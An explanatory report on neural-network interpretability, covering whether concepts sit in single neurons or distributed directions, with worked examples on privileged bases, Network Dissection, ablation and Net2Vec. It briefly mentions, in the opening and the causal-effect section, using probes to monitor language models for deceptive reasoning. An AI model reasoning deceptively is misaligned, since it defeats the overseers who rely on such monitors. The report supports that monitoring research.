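# Single neurons or distributed directions: which unit carries a concept in a neural network

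## Neurons, directions and the tests of whether either carries a concept

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the rules by adjusting the network's weights, often billions of them, until the outputs are good. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what the numbers between input and output stand for. Its researchers need a unit, some part of the network to which they can attach a meaning such as "dog" or "deception". The two main candidates are the single neuron and the direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. The choice matters in practice because anyone who wants to watch a large model for signs of deception must first decide which numbers to watch.

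In this report, a concept is a property that a person can name, and a feature is a property that the network itself represents or uses, whether or not anyone has a name for it. Researchers use both terms loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), nearly swaps the two meanings. Its "concepts" may lack any human description, and its "features" are the network's representations of concepts that humans can interpret.

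### Axes and directions

For each input, a layer with *n* neurons produces *n* numbers, its activations. The list of these numbers is the activation vector, a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a list of *n* weights. Its value on an input is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight (the dot product). A neuron is a direction with a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on every other neuron.

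Take a layer with two neurons, A and B, and four pictures:

| Picture | Neuron A | Neuron B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Poodle | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Car | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Teapot | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Sorting the pictures by neuron A's activation gives the order teapot, poodle, car, terrier. Dogs alternate with other things, so no cut-off on A separates them, and no cut-off on B does either. The direction with weights (1, 1) separates them with any cut-off between 3 and 5, so this layer holds the concept "dog" although neither of its neurons does.

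### Why some axes are special and others are not

Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates, (A + B)/√2 and (B − A)/√2. The terrier is now at about (3.5, −2.1), the poodle at (3.5, 2.1), the car at (2.1, −2.1) and the teapot at (2.1, 2.1). The first coordinate alone now separates the dogs from the car and the teapot.

If the next layer takes only weighted sums, applying this rotation to its weights as well leaves every sum unchanged, because (*Rw*)·(*Rx*) = *w*·*x* for any rotation *R*. A reader with weights (1, 1) got 5 for the terrier. After the rotation its weights are (1.41, 0), and 1.41 times 3.54 is again 5. The two networks behave identically, though only one has a dog neuron, so in a purely linear system whether a concept sits on an axis depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

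A nonlinearity changes this. ReLU, the simplest common one, replaces every negative number with zero, one coordinate at a time. It leaves the original activations unchanged because none is negative. In the rotated terrier, it replaces the −2.1 with zero, so turning the axes back gives (2.5, 2.5) instead of (4, 1). The next layer cannot undo that by rotating its weights. The point extends beyond ReLU. Singh (2026) proves in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that a fixed function acting separately on each coordinate can commute with every rotation only if it is linear.

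Researchers call a set of axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. A privileged basis can make features more likely to align with the axes during training, but it does not guarantee that they will. The 2017 Network Dissection experiment tested whether they do by rotating the units of vision networks.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain both spaces that have a privileged basis and spaces that don't. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running sum of vectors for each one, called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that every layer reads from the residual stream through one linear map and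 adds its result back through another, so rotating the stream and all the matrices that touch it would not change the model's behaviour. The stream therefore has no privileged basis. The hidden activations inside an MLP layer do have one, because a nonlinearity acts on each of them separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between these hidden activations and the MLP layer's output vector, which has no privileged basis.

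In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied the rotation to a real model, after replacing its normalisation step with one that works the same way however the axes are rotated. The model's test loss, about 3.02, barely changed, and retraining from a different random start changed it far more. The theory therefore holds for a finished model. But in a 200-million-parameter transformer, they found that a typical layer had extreme values in 20 to 60 of its 1,280 residual-stream coordinates. If features lay in random directions, large values would be spread thinly over all the coordinates.

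To measure this without an arbitrary threshold, they used kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher for distributions with heavy tails. The residual stream's kurtosis was far above 3, but randomly rotating the same activations brought it down to almost exactly 3. They then trained new models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models learned as well as the original, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of about 3. Transformers evidently do not need special axes in the stream, but something in training produces them anyway.

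They suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, but did not claim to have proved it was responsible. Adam scales the step for each weight by a running average of that weight's own squared gradient, and squaring coordinate by coordinate does not commute with rotation. Later work supports their suspicion. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes a variant, OrthoAdam, that computes these averages in a rotated basis and almost eliminates the outliers. Singh trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. The two models stayed equivalent under plain gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end the products of weights that determine attention differed by 56%.

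Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that randomly rotating the parameter space makes Adam train transformers worse. This does not contradict the 2023 result, because that experiment rotated only the activations passing between layers and left Adam to work in the weights' own coordinates. The fact that an axis stands out in the residual stream is therefore a poor reason to expect it to carry a concept, since the optimiser may well be the cause.

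### What an MLP neuron reads and writes

In the original transformer design, an MLP layer computes *W*₂σ(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁) + *b*₂, where *h* is the residual stream at one token, σ is the nonlinearity and the *b* terms are constants. Each neuron corresponds to one row of *W*₁, its input vector, and one column of *W*₂, its output vector. To compute its activation, the neuron takes the dot product of its input vector with *h*, adds its constant from *b*₁ and applies σ. It then multiplies its output vector by the activation and adds the result to the stream. A layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

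Llama, Gemma, Qwen and many other recent models use a gated version, which Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, take apart. A gated neuron has two reading vectors, a gate vector and a linear input vector, and its activation is a product:

activation = Swish(*w*_gate · *x*) × (*w*_in · *x*)

Here *x* is the normalised residual stream and Swish is a smooth variant of ReLU, *z*/(1 + e^(−*z*)). If the gate's dot product is 3, Swish gives about 2.86. With a linear input of 2, the activation is then about 5.7, and the neuron adds 5.7 times its output vector. With a linear input of −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts the same amount. When the gate's dot product is strongly negative, Swish is close to zero and the neuron has little effect. When the dot product is only weakly negative, Swish is slightly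 negative (about −0.27 at −1), so the neuron has a small effect in the opposite direction from the one a positive gate would give.

A gated neuron can have positive or negative activations, and the two can occur on different inputs and have opposite effects. Which inputs get the positive activations is a convention, because flipping the signs of both the linear input vector and the output vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. A researcher who looks only at the inputs with the highest activations sees the positive side and may miss the negative one.

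Gerstner and Schütze imagine a neuron whose gate vector detects that a verb should come next, and whose linear input and output vectors both lie along the direction for the next word "review". When a verb is due and "review" is already a candidate, the neuron adds more of "review". If the stream instead contains the opposite of that direction, the neuron pushes the stream further from "review". Comparing the linear input and output vectors in 12 real models, they found that the median neuron in the early and middle layers writes roughly along the direction it reads and so strengthens it, while the median neuron in the last layers writes against it. They also found many neurons whose gate and linear input vectors are nearly at right angles yet seem, to a human, to stand for the same concept, as if the neuron tested for it twice.

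The contrast between neurons and directions is blurred because a neuron is one axis of the MLP's hidden space but reads from and writes to directions in the residual stream. Adding a neuron's output vector to the stream to change a model's behaviour therefore uses both a neuron and a direction. The remaining dispute is whether the directions of the network's own neurons line up with concepts or whether researchers have to find others.

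### Local, sparse and distributed codes

In a local code, one neuron stands for one concept and nothing else. In a distributed code, each concept is a pattern over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in the patterns of many concepts. A sparse code lies in between, with only a few neurons active at a time.

Distributed codes can represent more concepts than local codes with the same number of neurons. Ten on-off neurons can represent 10 concepts if each concept has its own neuron, 45 if each concept is a pair of active neurons, and 1,024 if any pattern can be used. But a distributed code can become ambiguous when several concepts are present at once. If neurons 1 and 2 mean "dog", 3 and 4 "car", 1 and 3 "tree", and 2 and 4 "boat", then a dog beside a car activates all four neurons, and so does a tree beside a boat. A local code avoids this ambiguity because each concept has its own neuron.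 The theory of superposition, which concerns networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, is about when the extra capacity is worth the ambiguity.

Neuroscientists debated this question earlier. Around 1969 Jerry Lettvin coined "grandmother cell", largely as a joke, for a neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), Barlow defended the more moderate view that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible. This sparse code does not require one cell per concept.

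Recordings from electrodes implanted in epilepsy patients later provided evidence for both sides. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* reports that neurons there responded on average to only 1–3% of the pictures shown. One cell in the hippocampus fired 45% of its spikes in a session in response to a picture of Stonehenge. The most famous of these cells responded to different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. But *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* recounts that it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her *Friends* co-star, and did not respond to Aniston standing next to Brad Pitt, so the cell was very selective but not a grandmother cell.

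Researchers who built artificial networks set out the distributed view in 1986. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, treated concepts as patterns of activity over neuron-like units. Paul Smolensky's chapter in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986) examined how neural and conceptual descriptions of such a network relate, and Arora and colleagues still cite Smolensky for the claim that concepts need not line up with neurons. According to Barez and colleagues, individual neurons in Hinton's networks nevertheless encoded interpretable features of the concepts that the whole pattern represented. A network can thus represent a person with a distributed pattern and that person's traits with single neurons, so whether its code counts as distributed depends partly on which concepts one considers.

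Strict grandmother cells remain hard to find. Knauer and Rodner (*In Search of Grandmother Cells*, 2026) searched TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, for neurons tied to single medical diagnosis codes. The highest selectivity score was 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The neuron they judged the best match was statistically significant on two of four prediction tasks. However, they searched the embeddings that pass between layers, where the rotation argument gives the least reason to expect meaningful axes.

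### Four tests

"Carrying" a concept can mean several things, and much of the disagreement over neurons comes from people testing different meanings. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, define a unit as any single number computed from the network's input. This definition covers both neurons and directions, so researchers can apply the same tests to both.

**Selectivity** asks whether the unit is active when the concept is present and only then. It has two halves. Precision is the share of the unit's active inputs that contain the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's inputs on which the unit is active. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds to pets, and show it two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It is active on the first three. As a detector of "dog" it has perfect recall and a precision of two thirds. As a detector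 of "animal" it has perfect precision and a recall of one half. Only "pet" scores 1 on both. (They use the two names the other way round, because they treat the description as the thing that predicts the neuron.)

The most common informal check is to look at the inputs that activate a unit most and ask what they share. This measures only precision, so "animal" would pass. The same researchers tested 18 scoring methods on descriptions they had deliberately made too narrow or too broad. Only five, including correlation and the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), reliably gave both kinds lower scores.

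**Decoding** tests measure whether a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples, can recover the concept from the activations. In the table of four pictures, a linear probe would succeed completely if it read both neurons but fail if it read only one. A concept can also be decoded from a neuron that is not selective for it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures show dogs, and a neuron is active on all 100 and on 900 others. A probe that reads only this neuron gets about 95% right on a test set with equal numbers of dogs and other things, but in the full collection, nine in ten of the pictures that activate the neuron do not show dogs.

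Tests of **causal effect** check whether the network uses the unit. In ablation, researchers set the unit to zero or to its average over many inputs and measure what changes in the output. The average is often safer, since the unit may rarely be zero in normal use. In steering, they add a direction to the activations and check whether the behaviour changes accordingly. A neuron could be active on every dog and on nothing else, and so pass the selectivity and decoding tests perfectly, yet ablating it would change nothing if no later layer read the direction it writes to. Barez and colleagues raise a practical form of this concern, which is that a probe may detect deceptive reasoning, but checking whether the detection is a false alarm requires an intervention.

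A polysemantic neuron can pass the causal test for several concepts while failing on precision for each. It responds to apparently unrelated things, such as dogs and legal contracts, and ablating it may damage the model's handling of both.

**Prediction from a description** requires the most precise wording of the four tests. A person or language model sees only a written description of what the unit responds to and predicts the unit's activations on new inputs. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Suppose a neuron has activations of 0 on five pictures without dogs and 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 on five pictures with dogs. Its precision and recall for "dog" are both perfect. But if the description is just "dog" and the predictions are 1 for every picture with a dog and 0 for the rest, the correlation is only 0.43, because the description doesn't explain why one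 dog picture produces 16 times the activation of the others. If the dog in that picture fills the frame, "dogs, especially in close-up" would score far better.

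## 2012 to 2017: concept detectors in single units and the rotation test

Most of the early evidence that single neurons carry concepts came from selectivity tests on vision networks. In these tests, neurons responded to concepts that nobody had trained them to recognise.

### A face neuron, object detectors and a sentiment neuron

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) asked whether a network could learn to detect faces without any labels. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a network with a billion weights to rebuild each frame from the network's sparse internal activations. They then tested every neuron on 37,000 other pictures, of which 13,026 showed faces. For each neuron, they tried 20 evenly spaced cut-offs between its lowest and highest activation and kept the most accurate one.

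The best neuron correctly classified 81.7% of the pictures as face or no face. Answering "no face" every time would have scored 64.8%, so the neuron made roughly half as many mistakes. When the team removed every training frame in which a standard face detector found a face, the best neuron's score fell to 72.5%. The team used the same procedure to find a neuron for cat faces (74.8%) and one for human bodies (76.7%).

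Choosing the best of many neurons and scoring it on the same pictures inflates its score. The inflation was small here, since the best neuron in an untrained copy of the network reached only 67.0%. A bigger limitation is that Le and colleagues compared the face neuron with filters applied directly to the pixels, the best of which scored 74.0%, but not with combinations of neurons from its own layer. Training had clearly produced a neuron somewhat selective for faces, but a direction in the same layer might have done as well or better.

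Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, trained a network only to name scenes, such as "bedroom" or "art gallery". The network used the design of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and learned from 2.4 million pictures of 205 kinds of scene. Its convolutional layers apply each unit's weights at every position in the picture, so each unit produces a small map of activations instead of one number.

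For each unit, the researchers collected the pictures that activated it most. They covered one small patch of each picture at a time, at about 5,000 positions, to see which parts the activation depended on. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then looked at those parts of each unit's top 60 pictures, named a common theme and marked the pictures that did not fit it. In each layer, around 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their pictures.

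After the last convolutional layer, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, and each lamp unit responded most strongly to a particular type of lamp. The number of units that detected an object correlated more strongly with the number of scene types for which that object was the best clue (0.84) than with how common the object was (0.54). The network seems to have developed detectors for the objects that were useful for its task.

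In the best-known early example from language, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon reviews. The network reads text one byte at a time and updates 4,096 units after each. They then trained a linear classifier on the units to tell positive reviews from negative ones, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. One unit stood out, and a simple cut-off on this "sentiment neuron" classified 92.30% of a set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that read all 4,096 units. The unit also had a causal effect on the text the network generated. When they held it at +1, the network wrote positive reviews, and when they held it at −1, it wrote mostly negative ones.

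Radford and colleagues took the small gap between the two scores to mean that this one number held almost all of the network's information about sentiment, but that doesn't follow, because other units might carry the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by training classifiers on all the units except the sentiment neuron. On the film reviews, accuracy was 91.8% without the neuron, 91.5% with it alone and 92.3% with all the units. On a set of shorter texts, most random groups of 100 units beat the sentiment neuron, though the comparison favors the groups because they have many more units. Their result shows that other units also carried the information. However, they removed the neuron only from the classifier's input, not from the language model, so the network's response to fixing the neuron's value is still evidence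 that the network used it.

It is less clear why sentiment settled on one axis. Radford and colleagues suggested that their network's gates, which multiply activations one coordinate at a time, may encourage this. That would be an example of a privileged basis. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction, rather than a single neuron, captures most of sentiment in a range of later language models.

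### Why top-activating images settle little

Some of this evidence was open to an objection that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had raised in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), before the scene and sentiment results appeared. They looked at the pictures that most strongly activated individual units in a network that classifies handwritten digits, and found that the pictures for a unit shared something, such as a round stroke at the bottom. When they replaced the unit with a random direction, its top pictures looked just as alike. They got the same result with AlexNet and concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in the individual units.

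But they judged the rows of pictures by eye, and a handful of top pictures can look consistent even when the direction is a poor detector. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 pictures show dogs, and that a direction's values follow one bell curve for the dogs, centred on 2, and another for the other pictures, centred on 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. Nearly all of the top ten pictures will show dogs. But a cut-off at 2, which catches half the dogs, also lets in about 216 other pictures, so only 54% of the pictures above it show dogs. Someone who sees only the top ten cannot tell this direction from a perfect dog detector. Szegedy and colleagues noted that their analysis did not explain what happens on the rest of the inputs.

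The same weakness affects claims in favour of units. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, ran about 720,000 correctly classified photographs through AlexNet and found a unit for which 59 of the top 60 showed Monarch butterflies. This meets the 75% standard that Zhou and colleagues used to call a unit a detector. However, the collection contained 1,241 Monarchs, so the top 60 included only 5% of them, and 72 Monarchs did not activate the unit at all. Gale and colleagues also tried the cut-off that best balanced hits against false alarms, and more than 99% of the photographs above it showed something else. That figure is partly due to the rarity of Monarchs, since even a low false-alarm rate across so many photographs produces more false alarms than there are Monarchs, but the unit still could not be used to find Monarchs reliably.

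A single preferred image can also hide that a unit is polysemantic. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization (2016)* describes hidden units that respond to a variety of concepts, including one whose preferred image was a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub.

To compare units fairly with random directions, researchers needed to score both in the same way, using weak as well as strong activations on a large set of pictures.

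### How Network Dissection scores a unit

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, scored each unit by how well it could be used to mark the pixels that belong to a concept.

This requires pictures with labelled pixels. Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, combines five existing collections and covers 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Labels for scenes and textures apply to the whole picture, while most others apply to individual pixels. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

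The procedure for one unit has five steps:

1. Run every Broden picture through the network and record the unit's activation at each position of its map.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all pictures.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled picture, filling in the values between positions by bilinear interpolation (a weighted average of the nearest ones).
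4. Mark every pixel at which the enlarged map reaches the threshold.
5. Compare the marked pixels with the pixels labelled with each concept.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them:

IoU = Σ |*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ |*M* ∪ *L*|

Here *M* is the set of pixels marked for the unit in one picture and *L* is the set labelled with the concept. The sums run over all pictures that have at least one label of the concept's category, such as "object". Suppose there are three such pictures and the concept is "dog":

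| Picture | Dog pixels | Marked pixels | In both | In at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 400 | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Dog indoors | 600 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Cat | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 400 | 200 | 1,200 |

The IoU is 200/1,200, or about 0.17. Missing the second dog and marking the cat both lower it. IoU is therefore one of the few measures that passed Oikarinen and colleagues' checks for descriptions that are too narrow or too broad. For their imaginary pet neuron, IoU is 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 1 for "pet".

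Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its best IoU was above 0.04, which is a lenient standard. The unit in the example would still pass if only 60 of its 400 marked pixels fell on a dog, since 60/1,340 is about 0.045. Scores are this low partly because the marked pixels make up only about 0.5% of the total. Even if all of them fell on a concept that fills 5% of the pixels, the IoU would be about 0.1.

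A looser activation threshold would mark more pixels but change what the units seem to detect. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended account of the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues show two units that respond to horses and to paintings at the strict threshold. At a loose threshold, the best label for both is the colour brown.

Scores varied widely among the units that passed. In networks trained on scenes, the best train detector in ResNet-152 scored 0.293, while the best house detector in VGG-16 scored 0.070. Gale and colleagues examined the top-scoring bus units in three networks and found that no single class made up 75% of any unit's top 60 pictures. A "detector" in these results is therefore a unit that overlaps noticeably, but often not closely, with a concept.

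Bau and colleagues also checked the labels with human raters. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, raters judged 194 of the 256 units to be interpretable. They accepted the automatic label for 71% of these units and the human-written label for 91%. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few words for simple patterns.

The researchers summarised each layer by counting its unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that at least one of its units detects. Fifteen units that detect dogs would count once. The count depended on the network's task, much as the earlier work on scenes had suggested. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on single objects, and a network trained to add colour to grey pictures had almost no colour detectors. Tripling the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768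 units raised the count considerably, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added little.

### Rotating the axes

With this count, Bau and colleagues could directly test the claim by Szegedy and colleagues. If concepts appear in most directions, replacing the units with random directions should change which concepts the layer detects but not how many. If training instead lines concepts up with the units, the replacement should lower the count.

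The researchers took the 256 units of the last convolutional layer in an AlexNet trained on scenes and multiplied their activations by a random rotation *Q*, a 256-by-256 matrix. This gives 256 new values at each position, each a weighted sum of all the original units' activations. They treated each sum as a unit and scored it against Broden.

They also applied the rotation gradually. The matrix *Q*^α, with α between 0 and 1, turns the original axes part of the way toward their fully rotated positions, along the shortest path. In a layer with two units, if *Q* turned the axes by 45 degrees, *Q*^0.2 would turn them by 9 degrees. They measured the count as α increased in steps of 0.2.

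The number of unique detectors fell as the rotation increased, and the full rotation reduced it by 80%. In the extended account, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number fell in both.

The rotation caused no loss of accuracy, because whatever reads the layer can undo it. Rotated activations might still be harder to learn from, so Zhou and colleagues tested that too. They froze the convolutional layers, then reset and retrained the layers above them. Accuracy was 51.9% after training on the original activations and 51.7% after training on rotated ones. The number of nameable units in a layer therefore doesn't measure how much information the layer holds.

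The experiment also explains why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference between single units and other directions. Zhou and colleagues compared the best unit for each of five concepts with the best rotated direction for it. For "head", the pictures that most activated the rotated direction looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the unit's.

Some layers in later networks respond to rotation differently from AlexNet's. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations (2022)* describes the same test on ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, two networks with residual connections. Where no nonlinearity acts on the output of a residual block, the number of detectors stayed the same under rotation in a modified ResNet-50 and went up in ConvNeXt. These versions also had far fewer detectors before rotation. The theory of privileged bases predicts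 these results. The advantage that Bau and colleagues found for units holds in particular layers but can't be assumed for neural networks in general.

### Chosen directions and missing words

The rotation test compares units with random directions, which are a weak baseline. In a 256-dimensional space, almost all directions are nearly at right angles to any given one. Even the closest of 256 randomly rotated axes typically lies about 79 degrees from a direction chosen beforehand.

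Suppose AlexNet had a direction that detected dogs very well, with equal weights on 20 units. It would lie 77 degrees from each of those units, and neither the original axes nor the rotated ones would come near it, so the test would not detect it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot identify a group of units that jointly represent a concept. Finding out whether such directions detect concepts better than the best single units requires searching for them with labelled examples, as the Net2Vec experiments did in 2018.

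The other uncertainty comes from the fixed list of concepts. A unit that responds to the corner of a room is not counted, because Broden has no such label. A unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools may overlap too little with "chair" to count. These gaps lower the counts for both units and directions, but not necessarily equally. If the rotated directions tended to match properties that have no common English name, the list would exaggerate the units' advantage. An 80% drop is too large to dismiss for that reason alone, but it measures the loss of labelled concepts rather than the loss of features that the network uses.

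## 2018 to 2021: ablation, concept vectors and misleading neuron labels

Network Dissection measured what units respond to, but not whether the network relies on those responses. In 2018, researchers tested this by removing units and measuring how much the network's performance dropped. Others used labelled examples to search for combinations of units that represent a concept well, which the rotation test had not done.

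### Removing single units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the most selective units are also the most important. They used three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet (1,000 classes). For each unit, they computed an index of class selectivity:

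selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

They then set each unit to zero in turn and measured how much the network's loss rose on test pictures. A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of this rise. In the digit network, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the loss less, though nearly all of this effect came from the early layers. In the ImageNet network, selective units mattered no more than unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods based on highly selective units "may be misleading".

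However, they measured selectivity only for whole classes. An edge detector in an early layer helps with every class, so it can have a selectivity index near 0 even if it responds only to edges. They acknowledged that their results might not apply to units selective for features.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) found a different problem. Averaging accuracy over all classes hides large drops in a few of them. They took an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene and removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. Those two drops lower the average over 365 classes by only about 0.1 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

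For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. The largest of 365 per-class drops will look big partly by chance, so the researchers also removed random directions by rotating the activations and setting one of the new coordinates to zero. Removing a unit lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did. A unit's class selectivity predicted the damage to the worst-hit class reasonably well, but it predicted the overall damage poorly.

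Zhou and colleagues point out that the two sets of results are compatible. The drop in accuracy on particular classes is a better measure of whether a unit carries a concept than the drop in overall accuracy, since a unit that detects beds would not be expected to help classify waterfalls. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly reports that some units are important for most classes, some for specific classes and some for none.

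How far a network relies on single units also depends on how it was trained. Zhou and colleagues trained another AlexNet with dropout, which switched off a random half of the units in its last convolutional layer in each training batch. Removing a single unit from this network reduced accuracy on any class much less, and Network Dissection found far fewer interpretable units.

Ablation has a further weakness, because removing one unit has little effect if several units hold the same information. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided this by adding a term to the training loss that penalised or rewarded class selectivity in all units at once. A CIFAR-10 network kept its accuracy when they reduced the average selectivity by a factor of 2.5, and lost only about 2% when they reduced it nearly to zero. A network trained on a small version of ImageNet gained more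 than 2% from lower selectivity, while rewarding selectivity made every network worse. They also checked that the selectivity had not moved to other directions in the layer. Class-selective units are evidently not necessary for good accuracy, but a network that has them may still use them.

### Groups of units in classifiers and image generators

Zhou and colleagues also removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units this way lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units had almost no effect.

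Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied such groups in VGG-16, a larger scene classifier with 512 units in its last convolutional layer. They tested each class separately by asking the network to tell it from all the others, on a balanced set where guessing would score 50%. To avoid inflated results, they ranked the units on training pictures and measured the damage on different ones. For "ski resort", the results were:

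| Units kept | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Other classes showed the same pattern. Removing a class's top 20 units left an average accuracy of 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 points. The network therefore recognises each scene mostly from about 4% of the layer's units, so its code is sparse rather than local.

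This experiment shows that the units matter for recognising ski resorts, but not that the snow unit carries "snow", because the network has no output for snow. An image generator allows a more direct test because its output contains the objects themselves. Bau and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns random numbers into realistic pictures, trained on photographs of churches. They found the 20 units in one layer that best matched the trees in its pictures and set those units to zero. This reduced the number of tree pixels across 10,000 pictures by 53.3%. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

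Forcing 20 door units to high activations at chosen places in the picture added doors to buildings, in a size and style that suited the building, but almost never to the sky or a tree. These units have a causal effect on the concepts they match, but they do not control them alone. Removing the 20 best tree units left nearly half of the tree pixels, and the effect of the door units depended on what else was in the picture.

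### How much a combination of units adds

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, carried out the search for good directions. They used Broden, the labelled pictures from Network Dissection, and learned one weight per unit for each concept. To mark the pixels that belong to a concept, they computed

*M*(*x*) = σ( Σ *w*ₖ · 1[*A*ₖ(*x*) > *T*ₖ] )

*A*ₖ is the activation of unit *k* at one position, and *T*ₖ is the unit's threshold, set as in Network Dissection. The bracket equals 1 where the activation exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere. The sigmoid function σ maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1, and the method marks a pixel if that value is above ½, which means the sum is positive. A direction for "dog" might have a weight of 2 on a muzzle unit, 1 on a fur unit and −3 on a sheep unit. Fur on a dog would then give a sum of 1 and be marked, while fur on a sheep would also activate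 the sheep unit, giving a sum of −2, and be left out.

If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the formula becomes Network Dissection's single-unit detector, so single units and combinations can be compared directly. Fong and Vedaldi used training pictures to choose the weights and the best single unit, then scored both on other pictures. In a second task, they used the units' average activations to classify whole pictures by whether they contained the concept.

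The table gives the percentage of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single unit in AlexNet:

| Task | First convolutional layer | Third | Fifth (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking pixels | 91.6% | 84.0% | 75.7% |
| Classifying pictures | 87.8% | 85.0% | 88.1% |

Most of the exceptions were concepts with too few examples to learn good weights, or objects that filled less than 1% of the picture. Of the 133 concepts for which the combination did worse at classification in the last layer, 103 had at most 20 training examples. For some colours, though, the combination scored up to four times as high as the best unit.

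The combinations needed only some of the layer's units. In the last layer, performance at marking pixels peaked with 8 of the 256 units for materials and parts of objects, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For classifying pictures, about 15 units were enough for scenes and about 50 for most other categories. Units that did well alone tended to get larger weights in the combinations. Different concepts often shared units, such as one that responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

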